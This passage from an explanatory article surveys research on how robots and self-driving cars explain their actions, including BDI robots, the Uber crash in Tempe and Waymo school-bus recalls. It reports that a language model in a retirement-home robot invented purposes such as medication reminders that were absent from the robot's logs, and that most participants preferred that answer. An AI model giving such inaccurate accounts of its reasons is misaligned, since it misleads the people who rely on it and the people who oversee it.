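Another 382 people rated the 986 usable texts of the last three types for how satisfying, complete and detailed they were. Texts about purpose and texts about mechanism did about equally well, with advantages over counterfactual texts of 0.09 and 0.10 respectively on the study's scale. In one scene, the car turned right and stopped for pedestrians. A text about obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, and one about how the pedestrians and the sharp turn had influenced the car scored 4.78.

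The evidence for a preference for purposes comes instead from the raters' judgements of how far each text dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions. These judgements predicted their ratings of quality and trust better than anything else measured, including how far the text dealt with other road users or the road layout. This held even among texts that were supposed to be about mechanism. Most texts (73%) contained at least two types of explanation. People therefore seem to like an explanation that includes a purpose, but the study does not show that they prefer a purpose to a mechanism. The same person gave both ratings, so someone who liked a text may also have been readier to find a goal in it.

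The low scores for counterfactual texts are weak evidence against counterfactuals in general, because the writers were told to describe changes to the scene rather than give a reason. Gyevnar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne in which a program judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. People found the counterfactual "if the person had drunk 3 units" more satisfying than a statement of what had put the person over the limit. Counterfactuals may explain a simple rule with one threshold better than they explain a car's behaviour in traffic.

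Half of the writers were told that the blue car drove itself, and the others only that it was a car. This made no significant difference to the ratings or to how much purpose the raters found in the texts. Even among the plain descriptions, 38% contained purposive wording, such as waiting for pedestrians "to cross". People attribute purposes to vehicles so readily that their liking for such explanations is weak evidence that the purposes are real. Nobody could have checked the purposes in this experiment, since the cars were animations and the writers were onlookers.

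### Goals or beliefs

Some robots, built on a design called belief-desire-intention (BDI), contain goals that an explanation can report. The beliefs are what the robot's program currently treats as true, the desires are its goals, and the intentions are the plans it has committed to. Each plan in its library has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps, and a step can call another plan. When the trigger occurs and the robot's beliefs meet the condition, the robot adopts the plan. The program can explain a step by the goal it serves or by the belief that allowed the plan to start. Both explanations are faithful to the decision for the same reason as in ShopWorld: the robot used these goals and beliefs to choose.

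In *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, Kaptein (2020) tested whether people prefer a robot's actions to be explained by its beliefs or by its goals. The participants were 19 children aged 8 to 11 with type 1 diabetes and 19 parents at a Dutch diabetes camp. A small humanoid robot called Nao described nine things it had done to support a fictional boy, Jimmy, and gave both kinds of explanation for each. For example, it had told Jimmy to take dextrose when his blood sugar was too low. The belief it gave was that Jimmy did not yet know how to correct his blood sugar, and the goal was to teach him to cope with such episodes.

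Participants chose the explanation that best helped them understand the action. The median child chose the goal for six of the nine actions and the median adult for seven. Both groups significantly favoured goals, adults more strongly than children (p = 0.042). Kaptein suggests that adults want to know the aim of any instruction, while children may be more motivated to take the robot's point of view.

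Earlier studies that Kaptein reviews had mixed results. People who knew the subject, such as firefighters or people who could cook, preferred explanations that cite goals, while laypeople preferred explanations that cite beliefs. The families at the camp knew diabetes well, so their preference fits this pattern, but the results of a survey about kitchen robots do not.

### When an action is surprising

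In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 students and academics about a robot that does something unexpected in a kitchen. In one scenario, a user tells the robot to clear used cups off the table and into the dishwasher. The robot first goes to the dishwasher and opens it, although the table is nearer. For each scenario, participants rated their surprise, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six explanations from 1 to 5.

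| Content of the explanation | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The facts that led to the action | 4.38 |
| The same facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

Explanations that cited a goal did well at the camp and very badly in the kitchen, probably because the kitchen user had just given the order. "To load the cups" would give that user no new information, whereas the closed dishwasher door explains the detour. At the camp, the explanation cited the goal directly above the action, and the listeners had not set that goal. This agrees with Miller's point that an explanation has to supply what the listener lacks. A visitor to the kitchen who had not heard the order might well find the overall goal useful. Expertise can't account for the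 difference, since most adults know how to load a dishwasher.

Surprise was a good predictor of whether people wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3, so if half of the people at one level wanted an explanation, about 77% would at the next. The exact figure is uncertain because the 120 answers came from only 33 people.

Wang and colleagues turned these findings into two algorithms. One decides when to explain, using a list of the actions that a user expects to follow each action:

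1. Before the robot carries out a plan, the program compares each step with the list for the step before it.
2. If the step is not on the list, the program marks it for explanation.
3. It then adds the step to the list, so that it will not explain the same sequence again.

The list can start with familiar pairs, such as opening a door and going through it, and each user can have a separate list. The other algorithm chooses the content. It collects the conditions of the larger plans the action belongs to, then searches ahead for the first step that will change one of them. In the kitchen, it finds the condition that the dishwasher is closed and the later step that opens it. The robot can then explain that it is going to the dishwasher to open the door because the door is closed. The user can infer from this that the robot would probably have fetched the cups first if the door had been open.

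The list is a crude model of surprise because it contains pairs of actions without their circumstances. Once the robot has explained one trip to the closed dishwasher, it will stay silent on later trips, even if the door is already open and the trip makes no sense to the user, which is when an explanation would be most useful. Wang and colleagues built a working software prototype but did not test it with users.

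### Leaving out reasons

A BDI robot can also give too many reasons. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the example of an agent that has to get coffee. It can go to the kitchen with a staff card, to the office of a colleague called Ann, or to a shop. It picks up its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six reasons:

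- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the only two reasons left are that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one. The other reasons would also have been true if it had borrowed a card, so they don't explain the difference. If the person names no alternative, the program keeps every reason relevant to at least one possible alternative.

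Winikoff generated 1,000 random structures of goals and plans to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. When the full explanation had more than ten reasons, the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length, however long the full one was.

Shorter explanations were not always more popular. Winikoff analysed the answers of 104 people to an online survey with three scenarios about a pancake robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, one read contrastive explanations and one read none. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds of explanation directly.

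| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Preference | Contrastive preferred in two scenarios, full in two, no significant preference in two |
| Trust | Higher for both machines |
| Belief that the machine acted correctly | Higher in two of six scenarios |
| Self-rated understanding | Higher in one of six scenarios |
| Rated quality and level of detail | No significant difference |

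The result for understanding is weak, since one significant difference in six comparisons could easily be due to chance. It also concerns only how well people thought they understood the machine. The result for trust is more consistent, with medians of 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5 for contrastive explanations and 3.0 and 3.17 for full ones. But Winikoff excluded 27 people, about a fifth of those who passed the attention checks, because their answers to two sets of trust questions disagreed.

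People may sometimes have preferred the longer version because the foil was badly chosen. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. A reader wondering why the robot flipped it at that moment would have needed that fact.

Neither kind of explanation increased trust significantly compared with none, although Winikoff had expected any explanation to increase both trust and confidence. In two scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off.

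Kaptein reports a similarly surprising result from a longer study, in which children with diabetes used a support system for two and a half to three months. The children followed its task suggestions more often when it gave no explanation.

Such results are not necessarily evidence against giving explanations. An explanation that reveals a poor reason should lower people's confidence in the robot, and a child who understands why a robot suggests a quiz may reasonably decide to skip it. To find out whether trust has become more accurate, researchers would have to include machines that make mistakes and check whether people trust them less.

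### Fitting the answer to the person

A relative and a technician may need different explanations of the same action. Galeas, Bensch and colleagues developed a system for a robot in a retirement home, described in *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (2025). The robot's software records each event with its direct causes. When someone asks about an event, the system finds it in this log and infers from the wording of the question whether the person is a resident, a relative or a technician. A language model then rewrites the recorded causes as an answer.

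Thirty people, most of them staff of a university electronics department, chose among four versions of the answer to each of 12 questions. The language model was given both the person's role and the exact question for one version, only the role for another, only the question for a third, and neither for the fourth. Participants chose the version based on both in 72% of cases and the version based on the role alone in 16%.

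Some of the alternatives were weak. When Alberto's son or daughter asked about Alberto's lunch, the version without the question began, "Good morning, Alberto!", which greeted the wrong person. The participants were also imagining the roles, so the study can't show what real relatives or residents would choose.

One of the most popular answers contained invented purposes. A relative asks why the robot is moving around a resident's room. The log showed that the robot had finished a request, and its movement was described in storage as going to random places in a set area to look for another task. 26 of the 30 participants chose an answer that added that the robot might remind the resident to take his medication or help him find something, but neither purpose was in the recorded causes. A relative who believed this answer might rely on the robot for medication reminders that it had no plan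 to give.

### Wording and trust in ShopWorld

Wording can affect ratings even when the reasons stay the same. In 2019, Kasenberg and colleagues had 89 people read five dialogues with the ShopWorld robot. One group read the system's normal English. A second read the same reasons in a stilted translation of the formulas, such as "For every thing, eventually leave the store and holding thing". A third read short answers that the researchers wrote by hand, which referred to more important rules without saying what they were.

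Readers rated their agreement with three statements: that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, that they understood how it made decisions, and that they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way. The normal English scored significantly higher than both the stilted version and the vague answers on the first two. On trust, it scored significantly higher than the stilted version (p = 0.004), but its lead over the vague answers was not significant (p = 0.060).

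The comparison with the stilted version tested only the wording, because the same algorithm produced the reasons in both versions. The comparison with the vague answers also tested content, because those answers left out which rules the alternative would break. Neither comparison tested whether the reasons were correct, and no reader had to predict what the robot would buy with more money. A reader could agree with "I understand how the robot makes decisions" and still expect it to buy only the glasses if it had more money.

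### Preference, faithfulness and prediction

None of these robot and vehicle surveys combined ratings with a test of faithfulness or prediction. Kasenberg, Kaptein and Winikoff had good grounds for calling their explanations faithful, because they took them from the goals or rules in the design, but they measured only people's reactions. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether purposive explanations help people predict what a vehicle will do. Research on the alcohol-limit program and similar simple systems has measured both satisfaction and prediction. Gyevnar and colleagues report that counterfactual explanations did better on both, but the two measures may not agree for robots.

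Experiments that included predictions show that the measures can give different results. In the grid worlds, tests and corrections improved people's predictions without changing how well they thought they understood the robot. With the simulated rescue robots, Zhang and colleagues measured preference and prediction and had an expert check the explanations against the robots' known strategies. People had no significant preference between explanations based on the decision tree and those based on samples of behaviour, although only the decision-tree explanations helped them predict. Of these studies, this one came closest to combining all the measures, but the expert checked only a sample of explanations and did not test whether changing the stated cause would change the robot's action.

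Preferences are most useful for choosing among explanations already known to be faithful, such as a BDI robot's goal and the belief that triggered its plan. Where a language model is free to add reasons, most people can prefer a wrong explanation. In the retirement home study, people preferred the invented medication reminders by 26 votes to 4.

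## Field records and accident investigations

The retirement home robot could answer questions about its movements because its software had logged each event with its direct causes. A robot that works in one place for months can't keep all its sensor data, and it can't explain a failure if it has deleted the data from that moment. Accident investigators also depend on such records.

### A memory that summarises and forgets

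Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, describe a memory for ARMAR-7, a humanoid robot that does household tasks in a laboratory kitchen in Karlsruhe. The memory is a tree of notes with several levels:

- Snapshots list what the robot detected at one moment, such as the objects in view.
- Event notes cover a single action, a change in the scene or something a person said.
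- Goal notes cover the task that the events belonged to.
- Higher notes summarise longer periods, such as a whole day.

A language model writes the higher-level notes. In an example from a simulated kitchen, the robot opens a microwave, puts in a potato, closes the door and turns the microwave on and then off. The model summarises these steps as "I cooked Potato_4 in the microwave".

The goals recorded in ARMAR-7's memory come from its control program. If the skill for bringing someone an object calls the skill for grasping, the memory records the grasp as part of the bringing task. "I grasped the cup to bring it to you" is a faithful explanation because the bringing task triggered the grasp. A purpose that appears only in the language model's summaries is post hoc.

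Each note has a standard lifetime, for example 15 minutes for a snapshot and a day for a goal. When a note expires, a language model gives it a relevance score α, which can extend its life:

new expiry = old expiry + α × standard lifetime

A snapshot from 10:00 expires at 10:15. A score of 4 extends it to 11:15, and with a score of 0 the program deletes it. The score defaults to 0 unless the item is especially important or a rule protects it. The program leaves a marker in place of a deleted note, so the robot can tell a period it has forgotten from one in which nothing happened.

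The rules come from users. One user asked ARMAR-7 which people it had ever met, got a vague answer and said that this information would have been important. When someone later asked who it had met recently, the robot gave a name, a room and a date. The rules are in plain English, so an owner can read and correct them.

To answer a question, a language model starts at the top of the tree and opens notes that look relevant until it finds an answer. During several weeks of live use, new events took an average of 47 seconds to reach the tree, and 7.2 minutes at worst. If someone asks "Why did you do that?" right after the robot acts, the tree may not yet contain the action.

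### How often the answers are right

Bärmann and colleagues tested the memory on 20.5 hours of recordings from ARMAR-7, which they joined into longer histories. For each of 50 pairs of questions, they asked about a detail after its standard lifetime in memory had passed, told the robot always to remember that kind of detail, and later asked about a similar event.

| Memory | First answer fully correct | Second answer fully correct |
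|---|---|---|
| Forgets and learns from feedback | 12% | 20% |
| Forgets without learning | 8% | 14% |
| Keeps everything | 36% | 22% |
| Keeps everything and builds the tree only when asked | 32% | 44% |

The 70% rise in accuracy reported in the abstract is a relative increase, from 20% to 34% in a simulated household. On the real recordings, the learning memory's correct answers rose from 6 to 10. Counting partly correct answers as well gives a more encouraging rise, from 24% to 48%. The learning memory's tree was also about half the size of the one that kept everything.

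Forgetting greatly reduces accuracy when the history is long. In the longest simulated histories, a plain list of goal notes with nothing deleted gave fully correct answers to 72% of the second questions, compared with 20% for the learning memory. The list needed 3.6 times as much text processing per question, and the amount keeps growing as the robot gains experience. For a robot that may have to explain an accident, the extra processing could well be worthwhile.

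Most of the learning memory's errors occurred during the search, when the language model opened the wrong note, such as one about an earlier visit to the same place, even though the right note was still in the tree. The test questions were mainly about past actions and observations, such as when the robot last moved to the counter, so the scores don't measure how well the system explains why the robot did something.

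One conversation with ARMAR-7 suggests that "why" questions are harder. A user asked whether it had reached the fridge, and it said no. When the user asked why not, it said it had never tried. When the user asked both questions together, it said it had stopped on the way because the navigation was aborted, and that its history did not contain the reason. The program searches the memory separately for each question and does not see its earlier answers, so nothing keeps the answers consistent. A person who stopped asking after the second answer would have believed there was no fault to repair.

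The third answer was the most useful because it made clear that the cause was missing. Rules learned from users' questions are likely to leave such gaps, since nobody knows in advance which detail will explain a failure. The snapshots used for behaviour trees would preserve more information about the cause for as long as the robot stored them. A stored reasoning trace would record what the robot wrote before acting, which may differ from what made it act.

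### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's decisions from its logs. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h).

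| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
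| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted where an object would go partly by assigning it a goal. It gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an unknown object no goal and predicted that the object would stay where it was. The software also used an object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever it reclassified the object, so each reclassification removed the evidence that the woman was walking across the road.

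At 1.5 seconds the car planned to steer round her, and at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. The car was then about 22 m away at 19.3 m/s. Uber's software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and stopping at that rate takes

19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 m,

even if the brakes reach full force at once. The software classed the situation as an emergency and, as designed, suppressed braking for one second, so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. After that second the crash was still unavoidable within the braking limit. For such cases the design called for a warning sound and a gradual slowdown, without hard braking to soften the impact.

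Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The car was therefore following its test route and avoiding predicted collisions, under a constraint against unnecessary emergency manoeuvres. A purposive explanation that mentioned only the route and avoiding collisions would not account for the lack of emergency braking.

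The car slowed from 44.7 to 40.5 mph before the warning sounded because it was approaching a planned right turn at the next junction. It would have slowed on an empty road too. Someone reading the speed record could give a false purposive explanation, that the car was making a late attempt to avoid the woman.

Investigators could tell only from the log that the software had already been tracking the pedestrian for more than three seconds when she became visible in the video, about 2 seconds before the impact. Someone who saw only the video might conclude that she appeared too late for any system to respond. The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but records showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes of the trip and that her phone was streaming a television show.

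### What would have prevented the crash

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. These findings explain why the human operator did not prevent the crash, but explaining why the software did not brake earlier requires the discarded positions and the one-second delay.

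Investigators also examined whether the car's original equipment would have prevented the collision. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies regarded the two systems as incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the collision with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17, since braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but the margin is large.

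Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limit allowed even when a crash was unavoidable. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This is plausible, although Uber had to show that its cars were safe again and so had a stake in the claim. Even 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was almost 50 m away, far enough to stop within the old braking limit.

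The report's account of the design is detailed enough to predict what the old software would have done elsewhere.

| Situation | What the old software would probably have done |
|---|---|
| The same crossing in daylight, with the same changes of classification | Missed her path again |
| Someone crossing away from a crosswalk whom it always recognised as a pedestrian | Possibly predicted the crossing from her movement and braked in time |
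| A car ahead stopping so suddenly that only braking beyond the limit would avoid it | Waited a second, then slowed gradually if the crash was still unavoidable |

The last row involves no pedestrian or classification error. Someone who knew only that the car in the crash "failed to recognise a pedestrian" would not have expected the same delay behind another car. Every Volvo in Uber's test fleet ran the same software, so the explanation applied to all of them.

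### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless taxis because of an incident with a school bus. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car came out of a side street beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and down its other side.

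In December 2025, Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have an objective of not holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car might be in the way and moved it on to clear the road. An onlooker would more likely have guessed that the car had not recognised the bus.

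The explanation also identified what had changed. The car already had the objective of clearing the way, but the problem appeared only with a software version released on 20 August 2025. That version changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and as a result it too often classified the car as blocking someone. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus, which in ShopWorld's terms changed the ranking of two objectives.

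That explanation meets most of the standards set by Arnold and colleagues, at least if Waymo's account of its software is accurate. It gives a cause and an objective, and it supports the prediction that updated cars that stop for a school bus will stay stopped until the stop arm folds back.

The prediction soon failed. School officials in Austin, Texas, reported at least three more incidents after 17 November, according to The Washington Times (2025). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), whose findings are preliminary, describes a later incident on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students on the opposite side of the road. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who could advise it. The assistant answered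 "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

### What the first explanation missed

Waymo's first explanation described a car that yields to a school bus and then gives another objective priority. In January, a car queried an assistant hundreds of miles away about whether the bus's signals were active, and it moved after the assistant gave the wrong answer. Correcting the ranking of objectives would not help there, because a car that ranks them perfectly will still drive on if it accepts that the signals are off. The explanation may have been true of the autumn incidents and still have been too narrow to predict the winter ones, because it described only the software and the January decision also depended on the assistant.

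This is only one incident, and the NTSB has not yet determined its probable cause. The other incidents may have had different causes, or the original cause if the update did not work in every situation. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The review will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

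NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update was complete. The monthly rate may still have fallen, because the faulty version had been in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the update was up to a year. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 30 in the nine school months after it, most would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

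Calculating a true rate would require the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars met, including those they waited for correctly. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin that morning, but comparing the cars with human drivers would require the same figure for people. The Tempe report describes a real mechanism to a tenth of a second, but it has the same limit, because one crash isn't enough to tell how often the software lost track of people who crossed safely. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. In 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars, another vehicle had hit the Uber car, so the company's accident record gave little warning of this failure.

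### Duties to record and explain

US rules on vehicle defects required Waymo to explain its recall to NHTSA. A company that recalls vehicles must file a report under Part 573 of the federal regulations, describing the defect, how the company discovered it and the remedy. Waymo left the report's separate field for the cause of the defect blank and described the mechanism under the defect itself. NHTSA can also demand answers before any recall. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November 2025, asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and would file a recall for it, and the agency sent a formal request for information nine days later. In another investigation, NHTSA asked a company to identify the "causal and contributing factors" of each incident and to give the time at which a vehicle without a human supervisor had requested remote help. These rules require a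 company to explain a defect or an incident to a regulator, but they do not require a car to explain its decisions to a passenger or a parent at the bus stop. The quality of the company's explanation also depends on its own logs. In Tempe, Uber could supply a detailed log from a car it was still developing. The NTSB found at the time that the United States had no federal safety standards for automated driving systems and that companies' safety self-assessments were voluntary, and it recommended making them mandatory.
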